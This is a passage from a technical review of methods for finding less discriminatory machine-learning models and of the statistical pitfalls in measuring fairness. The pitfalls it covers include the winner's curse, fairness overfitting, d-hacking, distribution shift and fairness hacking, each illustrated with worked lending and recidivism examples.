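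Such models are hard to compare, since a fairness method may look good only because its underlying model predicts well. Cruz and Hardt addressed this by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing new cutoffs for each group that maximize the model's accuracy, with no fairness limit. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.80 and a disparity of 0.20, and model B has 0.77 and 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 0.79 and leaves A's at 0.80, A has the better underlying scores. Adjusting A's cutoffs to reach a disparity of 0.05 should then leave it at least as accurate as B.

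The experiment confirmed this expectation. On test data, the most accurate model with adjusted cutoffs matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within statistical error. In three of the five main tasks, the model with the best underlying scores had been trained with a fairness method, so these methods sometimes helped by improving the scores. But the strongest of them could take ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

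These results suggest that a team that wants small gaps in error rates, and is allowed to use group-specific cutoffs, should search for accuracy first and then adjust the cutoffs. A lender that is not allowed to use them still has reason to search for a fairer model, and can estimate how much accuracy it loses to the restriction by comparing that model with the adjusted one. The results cover only tabular data and gaps in error rates. Adjusted cutoffs might not work as well for images and text, where scores may be further from the best possible.

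Even the best method in the experiment can lose accuracy as the limit on disparity gets tighter. Making error rates exactly equal can also require the model to decide some cases at random. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 0.05 removes the need for randomness. Disparity also depends on how many groups are compared. On the income task, the most accurate model had a disparity of 0.38 across four racial groups but 0.16 across the two largest.

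### How hard is it to find a fairer model?

A lender might argue that a fairer model exists but would take too long to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If a lender sorts applicants into 20 types and decides which types to approve, it has about a million possible policies. With 50 types, it has about 10¹⁵. Finding a policy that keeps utility high while making the groups' approval rates match is like finding numbers in a long list that add up to an exact target.

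But they also prove that a lender with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the least discriminatory model as it likes. So a lender can cite the difficulty of the problem as an excuse for missing a tiny improvement, but not a substantial one. The proof doesn't cover a lender that has to learn from a limited sample, although other researchers have developed practical methods for many types of model.

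Simple searches can reduce disparity somewhat. In one test, Laufer and colleagues retrained a model on random resamples of its training data, measured the selection-rate gap of 100 versions on separate data, and chose the version with the smallest gap. On test data from the Adult dataset, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. The reduction was 1.7 points for logistic regression and 1.0 for random forests. Utility fell by 0.019 for logistic regression, rose by 0.012 for random forests, and did not change significantly for decision trees. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Changing only the random seed had an even smaller effect.

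These gains are small because the search never used fairness to decide what to train. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* finds that a random member of the Rashomon set is much less fair than the fairest member. This is because changes made without regard to fairness mostly cancel out. Suppose a bank has two groups of 1,000 applicants and can change 20 decisions in total without exceeding its accuracy tolerance. If every change narrows the selection-rate gap, the gap shrinks by 0.02. If each change is equally likely to narrow or widen the gap, the typical net effect is only about 0.0045.

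The same paper proves that the Rashomon set grows very quickly as the tolerance increases. It advises companies to search with the largest tolerance their business can accept, but to expect to lose that much accuracy, because on large datasets the average model in the set is less accurate than the best one by almost the full tolerance.

The difference between a random and an optimal model probably overstates what a real search could gain. The paper counts every possible assignment of decisions to people as a model, even if no training algorithm could produce it. A search restricted to models that a lender could train has fewer ways to reduce disparity. Laufer and colleagues' retraining test probably understates the gain, because it covers only slight variations on one model. The achievable reduction probably lies between the two estimates.

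### Exact search for simple models

For linear models, a team can look for the fairest model directly. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, solve

$$\min_{w}\ \text{disparity}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad FNR(w) \le FNR_0,\ \ FPR(w) \le FPR_0$$

where w is the set of weights in the model and the subscript 0 marks the lender's current model. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused. Limiting both error rates protects the lender's profit better than limiting total error would. If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, a model that makes ten more good loans and ten more bad ones has the same accuracy but loses money.

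Most training algorithms replace error counts with smooth approximations that are easier to minimise. Gillis and colleagues count the errors exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for each applicant that records whether the model misclassifies that person. A solver divides the possible weights into regions, calculates the smallest disparity that any model in each region could have, and discards regions where no model can beat the best one found so far. At any point it can provide the best model found and a lower bound on the disparity of all models that meet the limits.

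Suppose a lender's model has a gap of 0.05. If the solver finds a model with a gap of 0.02, the lender has a fairer alternative. If the lower bound on the gap is 0.048, no linear model within the limits can narrow the gap by more than 0.002, which rules out any meaningful improvement. If the best model found has a gap of 0.048 and the lower bound is 0.01, a much fairer model may or may not exist. A negative result applies only to linear models with those features on that dataset, so another type of model or additional features might still help.

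Gillis and colleagues tested the method on credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company, on German Credit, and on an income prediction task. For each dataset, they used a logistic regression and a random forest as current models and simulated three lending conditions, for 18 audits in total. They measured disparity as the gap in false negative rates between men and women or, for FICO, between people with short and long credit records. The solver ran for up to an hour per audit and found a provably optimal model in 14 of them. The search reduced disparity in all 18 audits on the data used for the search and in 15 on separate test data.

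The table gives the results when the current model was a logistic regression under standard conditions:

| Dataset | Gap on search data, current → alternative | Gap on test data, current → alternative | False negative rate on test data | False positive rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
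| Income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result is the best evidence here that a search can reduce disparity substantially with little increase in error. The gap fell by more than three-quarters on new data, while each error rate rose by about one percentage point. On German Credit, however, the alternative approved nearly twice as large a share of the people who would default, although it had met both limits on the search data. That search used only about 200 people, so the solver could fit the weights to individual cases.

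This problem also occurred outside German Credit. On test data, the alternative had a higher false positive rate than the current model in all 12 audits of the two credit datasets. Under tighter lending conditions, the FICO regression's false positive rate rose from 3.9% to 8.2%. Its false negative rate fell, so part of the apparent gain in fairness came from approving more applicants. A lender that wants to know whether an alternative reduces disparity without raising either error rate therefore has to check both rates on new data, even if the solver has proved that the model meets the limits on the original data.

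These results support the claim that a search can greatly reduce disparity with little loss of performance when the current model has a wide gap and there is plenty of data. They give little support for the claim that disparity can generally be reduced without any loss, and where the gap is already small, there is little left to remove.

### Mapping the good models

An exact solver returns one model for one measure of disparity. A team that later changes the measure or adds a requirement has to run the solver again. Mapping the whole set of good models avoids this, but the set is usually enormous. Most mapping methods also work for only one type of model, and a team rarely knows in advance which type will be best.

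The CASHomon set, which Ewald and colleagues introduced, removes this restriction. The first part of the name stands for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation". For M types of model, the set is

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{F}_M : R(f) \le R(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where each 𝓕 contains the models of one type that the team can produce from its data by varying the hyperparameters. The important change is that the best model now comes from all the types together. Suppose boosted trees reach an error of 0.200, the best single decision tree reaches 0.215, and the tolerance is 5%. The limit is then 0.210, and no single tree qualifies. A search restricted to single trees would set its limit at about 0.226 and accept models 13% worse than the best available.

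Ewald and colleagues use Gaussian processes, as FairBO does, to predict the error of untried configurations, so they can find the set without training every one. The limit depends on the best model's error, which is also unknown. If the lowest error could be anywhere from 0.195 to 0.205, the limit is between about 0.205 and 0.215. A configuration with a predicted error of 0.196 to 0.203 is in the set, one with 0.220 to 0.240 is out, and one with 0.208 to 0.218 is undecided. The algorithm next trains the configuration that should best help settle both the limit and the undecided cases.

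Across nine datasets with at least 40,000 candidate configurations each, this method identified members of the set more accurately on average than the alternatives, including ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On a version of COMPAS, it found 178 boosted tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 single trees and some models of every other type tested. Ewald and colleagues did not measure disparity, so it is unknown how much fairer a model from the wider set could be. But their results show that models of different types can perform about equally well while relying on different features, which is a good reason to include several types in a fairness search.

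Decision trees let researchers map the set of near-optimal models more completely. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four, and exact methods often run out of time or memory. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, approximate the set of near-optimal trees by quickly estimating how good a tree could become after each split. They score a tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, so lower scores are better.

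Suppose the best score is 100 and the team will accept anything up to 103. To test a first split on income, PRAXIS quickly builds a reasonable tree on each side. These score 45 and 57, for a total of 102, so it keeps the split. If the same test for age gives 50 and 58, the total is 108, so it rejects that split and never explores the trees below it. For income, it then looks for all left-hand trees that score at most 46, which is 103 minus 57. If it later finds a right-hand tree that scores 54, it raises the left-hand limit to 49 and searches again. The method can miss good trees when the quick estimate is too high.

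On 22 datasets where an exact method could finish, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the good trees on average. On a customer dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, compared with more than 34 hours for the exact method. A team can then calculate any fairness measure for every tree on the list and pick the one that scores best. Heile and colleagues suggest this use but report no fairness results. Even a nearly complete list could lack the fairest tree. The list also depends on performance on the training data, so a tree that looks fair on that data may not stay fair on new applicants.

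A team that already knows its fairness measure can search the Rashomon set directly for models with the desired property, without listing every model in the set. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) does this for linear models and decision diagrams, which are similar to decision trees.

All these methods assume that the searcher has the data and resources to train many models, but a rejected applicant who wants to challenge a large model seldom does. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them. They derive a formula for how the Pareto front of prediction loss and selection-rate gap changes with scale. The challenger fits the formula to the small models, then predicts the front for models as large as the disputed one. If the disputed model is far from the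 predicted front, a fairer model with similar performance probably exists.

The challenger would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data the developer used. The formula assumes a particular process for generating the data and a kind of symmetry in the best models. In simulations it held up even when these assumptions failed, but Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. The formula can indicate that a fairer model exists, but it doesn't produce one.

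### What near-equal models mean for individuals

A fairness search is possible because good models vary, but this also means that a person's outcome can depend on which good model a team happens to choose. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20% if they make their mistakes on different people. For someone near the cutoff, the choice of model may determine whether they get a loan or leave prison early.

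Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured this effect for a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate how likely prisoners are to return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Its scores inform decisions about parole and sentence conditions. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring models and searched for ones with smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models whose training error was within one percentage point of the starting models'.

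Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for an average of 91% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of these people, but for the rest, more than 550 people, the prediction depended on which model was used. Most of those 550 or so had scores close to the cutoff.

This is much more agreement than the models' accuracy alone guarantees. Under Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time. The models weighted the prisoners' characteristics quite differently, but they mostly made mistakes about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have increased agreement, since every model had to have small gaps between groups and could never raise a person's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation.

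Fairness is a reason to choose one of the 78 models, but a prisoner could still ask why an equally good model's lower score should not count. The researchers considered averaging the models or picking one at random for each person. They preferred to give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment.

On the 2019 releases, this policy compared with the ordinary scoring models as follows:

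| | Ordinary scoring models | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Did not reoffend, but classed as likely to | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffended, but classed as unlikely to | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rates | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest gap between groups in false negative rates | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

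Accuracy rose partly because 71% of these people did not reoffend, so a policy that predicts "no" more often is right more often. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, hardly changed. The policy mainly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Far fewer people were wrongly labeled high-risk, but the share of reoffenders who went unflagged nearly doubled. In lending, the equivalent policy would approve anyone whom at least one good model would approve, and the lender would pay for the extra defaults.

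The 30% figure may also understate how many people are affected. It comes from one prison system, one type of model and the 78 models that the search found. Singh and Castillo did not look for a good model that would change the result for a particular person, so some people who received the same prediction from all 78 might receive a different one from another good model.

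## Why does the chosen model look fairer than it is?

A measured gap depends partly on how a model treats two groups and partly on which people happen to be in the validation set. Choosing the smallest of many measured gaps therefore favors models that were lucky as well as models that are fair, so the chosen model's true gap is usually larger than its measured one.

This is the winner's curse, which takes its name from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the company with the most optimistic estimate of the field's value tends to win and pay too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of such cases. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions, groups of three or four bidders made some profit while groups of six or seven lost money, because the highest of many estimates is more extreme than the highest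 of a few. Each configuration in a fairness search acts like another bidder.

### How uncertain one measurement is

Suppose a bank measures a model on 200 protected applicants, of whom it approves 40%, and 800 reference applicants, of whom it approves 50%. The measured gap is 0.10, but another 1,000 applicants from the same population would give a somewhat different number. The standard error describes the typical size of this variation:

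$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{prot}}(1-p_{\text{prot}})}{n_{\text{prot}}} + \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{n_{\text{ref}}}}$$

Here p is a group's approval rate and n is its size. The protected group contributes 0.40 × 0.60 / 200 = 0.00120, and the reference group contributes 0.50 × 0.50 / 800 = 0.00031. The square root of their sum is about 0.039.

The protected group makes up a fifth of the sample but accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the disparity estimate. Adding 200 protected applicants would cut the standard error to 0.030, while adding 2,400 reference applicants would cut it only to 0.036. A large validation set can therefore still give an imprecise estimate of disparity if it includes few protected applicants.

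Accuracy can be measured much more precisely because everyone in the sample counts towards it equally. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error of its accuracy on the same 1,000 people is 0.013, a third of the gap's standard error.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the measured gap follows an approximately normal distribution when both groups are large. A 95% confidence interval then extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap, which in this example gives a range from 0.02 to 0.18. The paper uses a different method for small groups, but a handful of people provides little evidence under any method. It calculates that if a model refuses 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can detect that the model disadvantages it, even if all its members are refused.

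### The lowest of 100 measurements

Suppose the bank wants a gap below 0.05 and trains 100 configurations that all have a true gap of 0.10. None of them qualifies, but each has about a 10% chance of appearing to, because sampling error can put its measured gap more than 0.05, or 1.29 standard errors, below its true gap.

If the 100 measurements were independent, the chance that at least one fell below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.90¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. The bank would almost certainly find a model that seemed to meet its threshold. The expected lowest gap is

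$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest measured gap}] = \text{true gap} - c_N \times SE$$

where c_N is the expected largest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is 2.51, so the expected lowest gap is 0.10 − 2.51 × 0.039, or about 0.002. The bank would report near-perfect equality for a model that approves the protected group ten percentage points less often.

### Models measured on the same people

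Real measurements are not independent, because a team usually measures every configuration on the same validation set. If that set happens to contain unusually creditworthy protected applicants, all 100 models will look fairer than they are. One can split the error in each measurement into a part that all the models share and a part specific to each model:

$$\text{measured gap}_i = \text{true gap} + SE\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

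Z and the εᵢ are independent standard normal draws, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. The shared part moves every model by the same amount and has no effect on which one looks fairest. Only the specific part creates a winner's curse, so the expected lowest gap becomes

$$\text{true gap} - c_N \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the expected lowest gap among the 100 models is about 0.056 instead of 0.002. The table shows how the expected lowest gap changes with the number of configurations.

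| Configurations | Expected lowest gap, independent errors | Expected lowest gap, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | −0.026 | 0.044 |

The negative value means the model would appear to favour the protected group. Increasing the number of configurations from one to ten lowers the expected minimum more than increasing it from ten to 100.

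A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for similar models. At these approval rates, two models with that correlation disagree about roughly 10% of applicants, which is close to the 9% average disagreement between the prison risk models that Singh and Castillo built. A search across different model types would probably produce more disagreement and a stronger winner's curse.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of similarity for 66 models that classify photographs in ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For two models of average accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, the expected lowest gap in the bank's search would be 0.038. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity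 among models from a large hyperparameter search.

Correlation weakens the curse but does not make the bank's result trustworthy. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one of the 100 models shows a gap below 0.05 is about 43%, compared with 10% for a single model. When the shared error is favourable, many of the models may pass. A team might take this as strong confirmation, even though the passes result from the same lucky error.

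A larger sample is the most effective remedy. With 20,000 protected applicants and 80,000 others, the standard error falls to 0.004 and the expected lowest gap among the 100 correlated models is 0.096. The winner's curse may therefore matter little when a national mortgage lender compares large groups, but it may matter a lot for a small lender, or for a large one that examines a small group.

### Some of the improvement is real

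Searching is useful only if the true gaps differ between configurations. Suppose they vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The part of the measurement error specific to each configuration has a standard deviation of 0.017, which raises the standard deviation of the measured gaps to about 0.027. The lowest of 100 measured gaps will average about 0.034, but that configuration's true gap will average about 0.062.

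The search therefore helped, because a gap of 0.062 is much better than 0.10. But the bank would be wrong to say that the model meets a limit of 0.05. About 57% of the apparent improvement of 0.066 is real. This share equals the variance of the true gaps divided by the total variance of the measured gaps (leaving out the shared error), so it is smaller when the models are all similarly fair or the sample is small.

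Measurements can be biased as well as noisy, and *Decision System Engineering* points out that the search then selects a model partly because its measurement is biased. If one preprocessing variant fills in missing incomes in a way that hides refusals in the validation data, a search will tend to select it. More data of the same kind would not fix this.

### What accuracy searches had already shown

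Machine-learning researchers knew about this problem long before they studied it in relation to fairness. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a model on each one by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The estimated error fell with every tuning step. They could also calculate the true error because they had designed the data. It fell at first but began to rise after 30 to 40 steps, as further tuning fitted the model to chance patterns in the sample.

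They concluded that a measure used for choosing models needs low variance at least as much as low bias. If an estimate is too high by the same amount for every model, the best model is still chosen, but random errors can change the ranking. In their experiments on real data, the performance lost to such errors was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

Later evidence suggests that the damage is usually smaller. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies of predictive performance. They looked for *overtuning*, which occurs when the chosen configuration does worse on new data than one that led earlier in the search. Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved performance, about 60% had no overtuning, and in about 10% the chosen configuration was worse than the first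 one tried. The results differed greatly between studies, and in some, more than half of the runs showed overtuning.

A team with a fairness threshold needs an accurate estimate of a model's fairness gap as well as a correct ranking of the models. It can choose the fairest model available and still be wrong that the model's gap is under 0.05. Schneider and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, a difference between a model's validation score and its true performance, from overtuning. They consider it less important in ordinary tuning, where the scores only have to rank the models correctly.

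Evidence from public benchmarks is also reassuring. Schneider and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues that found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where contestants submit many models to the same test. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark, both of which had been heavily used for years. According to Mania and colleagues, accuracy fell on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too.

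This is a good reason not to dismiss every search result, but it is less reassuring about fairness. Accuracy on ImageNet is measured on all 50,000 validation images, whereas the gap in the bank's example depends mostly on 200 people. Evidence on smaller datasets is also less favourable. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Fabris and Freitas in which validation scores often failed to match test scores on datasets with 1,000 records or fewer. They also cite work by Schröder and colleagues, who found a larger mismatch for Bayesian optimisation than for random search, although Bayesian optimisation also found slightly better models. When an algorithm uses earlier measurements to choose which configurations to try next, as FairBO does, errors in those measurements can also influence its choices.

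### Fairness overfitting during training

A model can also look fairer than it is before anyone compares configurations. A method that enforces fairness in training adjusts the model's weights until the gap between groups is small in the training data, but the gap may be larger for other people. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues measured this on four datasets in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018). On COMPAS, for example, they allowed each group's true positive rate to be at most five percentage points above the overall rate.

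They then split the training data in two, using one half to set the model's weights and the other to determine how strongly to enforce the limits. In the table, a violation is the amount by which the worst result exceeded its limit on test data, so a negative number means the model stayed below every limit. All figures are averages over 100 random splits.

| Dataset | Violation, all data used for both | Violation, data split | Error, all data used for both | Error, data split |
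|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Without the split, the models met their fairness limits on the training data in every dataset except the business records, but exceeded them on the test data in all four. Splitting the data helped in three of the four but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can overfit the second half too. However, only a few numbers depend on that half, one for each fairness limit, compared with thousands of weights in a neural network.

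Large neural networks can make the problem worse because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. A network that makes hardly any mistakes on its training data has nearly equal error rates across groups there, however it performs on new people. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained image networks on CelebA and found that the gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. They attribute this to small subgroups, because equalized odds depends on the error rate for each combination of group and outcome, and some combinations are rare.

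Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found something similar with chest X-rays in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained one ordinary network and several with penalties meant to equalise performance for men and women. On the training data, the average AUC gap between men and women was at most 0.004 for the ordinary network and for the three with penalties applied to that data. On the test data, the gap was 0.047 for the ordinary network, 0.087 with a penalty on unequal error rates and 0.076 with a penalty on unequal selection rates. A third penalty reduced the test gap to 0.028 but increased disparities between age groups.

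The evidence that two of the penalties made the model less fair is weak, because the test set had only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the average gap was between 0.005 and 0.011 for all four networks. This larger sample supports the more modest conclusion that the penalties made little difference to fairness on new patients.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, give the problem a formal definition. The *fairness generalisation error* is the expected disparity on new data minus the disparity on the training data. They prove upper limits on this error that depend on two things. One is the mutual information between the trained model and its training data, or how much the model reveals about the particular people it learned from. The other is the size of the groups, which enters the limit for selection rates through

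$$\frac{1}{n_0 + 2} + \frac{1}{n_1 + 2}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 1,000 people split evenly, this term is 0.0040. With 200 in one group and 800 in the other, it is 0.0062. The smaller group dominates here for much the same reason as in the standard error.

In experiments on COMPAS, ordinary training and three fairness methods all produced larger gaps on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods had twice the error of ordinary training. A method can therefore look better than ordinary training mainly because it fits the training data more closely.

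The theory suggested putting equal numbers from each group in every batch of training data. With 2,500 training records, this lowered the test disparity between men and women from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another. For a third, it fell only from 0.136 to 0.126, so the claim by Laakom and colleagues that balancing consistently reduces disparity by an order of magnitude is too strong. The results also cover only test disparity, so we can't tell whether balancing reduced overfitting or just produced fairer models.

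### D-hacking

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term *d-hacking*, short for discrimination hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample although its fairness does not generalise. The name refers to *p-hacking*, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until a result becomes statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate. For example, a company that doesn't want to pay for a thorough search or give up accuracy could try several splits of its data and report the one on which its model looks fairest. An honest team can also d-hack by accident if it measures fairness only once.

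To demonstrate the risk, they trained four types of model to reduce the selection-rate gap between men and women, using Fairlearn, a software toolkit that includes methods for enforcing fairness. They trained each model on ten random splits of two datasets, mortgage applications from Boston and German Credit, with 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. The table compares each model's average gap with its gap on the split where logistic regression did best.

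| Model type | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, best split for logistic regression | German Credit, average | German Credit, best split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

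On the mortgage data, logistic regression had the largest average gap, about twice that of any other model. Yet on one of the ten splits it had the smallest. A team that happened to use that split would have picked the least fair type of model and reported a gap a third of its usual size. The team could not have spotted the problem from accuracy, which was 92.6% on that split and 92.3% on average.

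The experiment used small test sets, each with about 550 of the 2,754 mortgage records or 200 of the 1,000 German Credit records. With so few people, even a perfectly fair model will usually have a measured gap above zero. If a test set had 100 men and 100 women and a model approved 70% of each group in the long run, the measured gap would still average about five percentage points. The German Credit averages of 8% to 9% are not far above that, and the differences between the four model types are too small to mean much.

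Chance in the test set probably can't explain all of the mortgage result. Logistic regression's gap fell by 13 points, while the standard error would be about three points if a fifth of the test applicants belonged to the smaller group and the model approved 90% of everyone. The model was retrained on every split, so some of the ten versions were probably fairer than others. The version from the best split may really have had a smaller gap, and testing it on new applicants would show whether it did.

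Black, Gillis and Hall also chose which split to show after seeing the results, so their table shows that a misleading result can occur but gives little idea of how often. They used one random seed and mostly default settings, and picked the best of ten splits rather than the best of hundreds of configurations, so they did not measure the winner's curse of a full search.

In further tests, more sophisticated models had the same problem. One was a logistic regression trained with a method designed to protect combinations of groups, such as older women. Of four models tested on five splits of German Credit, it had the smallest gap on the first split (0.85%) but the largest on average (9.85%). Among four neural networks trained on the mortgage data, the one with the largest average gap was the fairest on one of the splits.

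### When the population changes

All the errors described so far come from having too few people. A model can also become less fair because the people it is used on differ from the people it was tested on, a difference researchers call *distribution shift* or population shift.

Suppose a model approves 70% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, in both the protected group and the reference group. In the city where the bank tests it, half of each group is self-employed, so the model approves 50% of each and the gap in approval rates is zero. The bank then offers loans in a rural area where 70% of protected applicants and 40% of reference applicants are self-employed. The model now approves 42% of the protected group and 54% of the reference group, a gap of 0.12.

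The first measurement was not a result of chance. Measuring the gap on a million applicants from the city would have given the same result, and so would testing a single model once with no search. Statistical corrections for comparing many models account for chance in samples from one population, so they cannot fix this kind of error. Even a certificate that the gap in the city is below 0.05, though true, would not help rural applicants.

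Populations can change in several ways. The share of each group among applicants may change, or the default rate may rise in a recession. Applicants may have different incomes or jobs, as in the example. The relationship between the records and repayment may also change, so that a feature that used to predict default no longer does. A model can also change the population it is used on. Black, Gillis and Hall cite work on healthcare systems meant to reduce hospital admissions, which became less fair over time because they changed who was admitted.

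In their second experiment, they trained and tested four models on data from one place, then tested them on data from another. For the mortgage models, the first place was Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and the second was a more rural part of the region. For the models that predicted income from census data, the first was California and the second was Tennessee.

| Model type | Gap in Suffolk County → rural area | Gap in California → Tennessee |
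|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.69% → 30.63% | 3.52% → 9.66% |
| Decision tree | 6.81% → 12.07% | 7.83% → 10.22% |
| Random forest | 1.02% → 5.94% | 8.81% → 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% → 2.68% | 3.26% → 11.48% |

All eight gaps grew, and in both cases a different model was fairest in the new place. The mortgage models also became more accurate after the move. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 82% to 92% while its gap more than tripled, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

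Some of these changes may still be due to chance. The accuracies for Suffolk County are all multiples of 1/127, so the test set may have had only 127 people. With an approval rate of 90%, the standard error of a gap would then be at least five percentage points, so the difference between 1.02% and 1.12% would be meaningless. Only the 22-point increase for logistic regression looks clearly larger than chance would produce.

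The income data are better evidence because they include about 9,800 test records from California and 3,400 from Tennessee. If there were about as many men as women, the standard error in Tennessee was less than two points. The gaps for logistic regression and the support vector machine grew by six and eight points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the decision tree's increase of 2.4 points and logistic regression's narrow lead over the decision tree in Tennessee.

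Eight increases out of eight is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the four models in each row of comparisons were applied to the same two sets of people, so the experiment contains only two independent moves. Black, Gillis and Hall describe it as a brief illustration and refer to a larger study by Ding and colleagues, who compared models across US states and years. In that study, both accuracy and fairness could change in either direction when a model was moved to another state, so the gap may grow after a move but does not always do so.

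Searching for a small gap may increase this risk. In the self-employment example, the model looked fair in the city only because self-employment was equally common in both groups there. A search that measures only the gap in the city can't detect this problem, and may select such a model over one whose gap is slightly larger but stays the same elsewhere. The chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues trained in Boston sometimes showed this pattern.

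A team can distinguish the two problems by collecting new data. If the gap is larger in a fresh sample from the original population, the first result was probably lucky. If the gap stays small there but is larger among the people who will face the model's decisions, the population has changed. Some training methods aim to produce models that stay fair when the population changes, but each has a drawback. According to Black, Gillis and Hall, some need a complete account of what causes what in the data, others need records from the new population, and others lose a lot of performance by guarding against changes that may never happen.

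## How can the way fairness is measured make an unfair model pass?

After a search ends, a team can still change the result of its fairness test without changing the model. The team chooses which groups to compare, which people to test the model on and which measure to report, and any of these choices can make a wide gap look narrow. *Fairness hacking* means varying these choices until a fixed model looks fair. Unlike d-hacking, which relies on a lucky sample, it can work even with unlimited data, because every number the team reports may be correct.

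### One model, 28 evaluations

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much these decisions matter in a second study of their 61,440 health insurance models. They kept every model and its predictions fixed and varied three decisions about the evaluation:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Racial groups | all nine separate; White people against everyone else |
| Groups left out of the training data | keep them in the test; leave them out there too |
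| People tested | everyone; the largest region; the region with the largest share of White people; Los Angeles; San Francisco; people without military service; US citizens |

These options give 28 evaluations per model, for a total of 1,720,320 values of the equalized odds difference, again taken as the largest gap between any two groups. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 values differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, the lowest value was 0 and the highest was 1.

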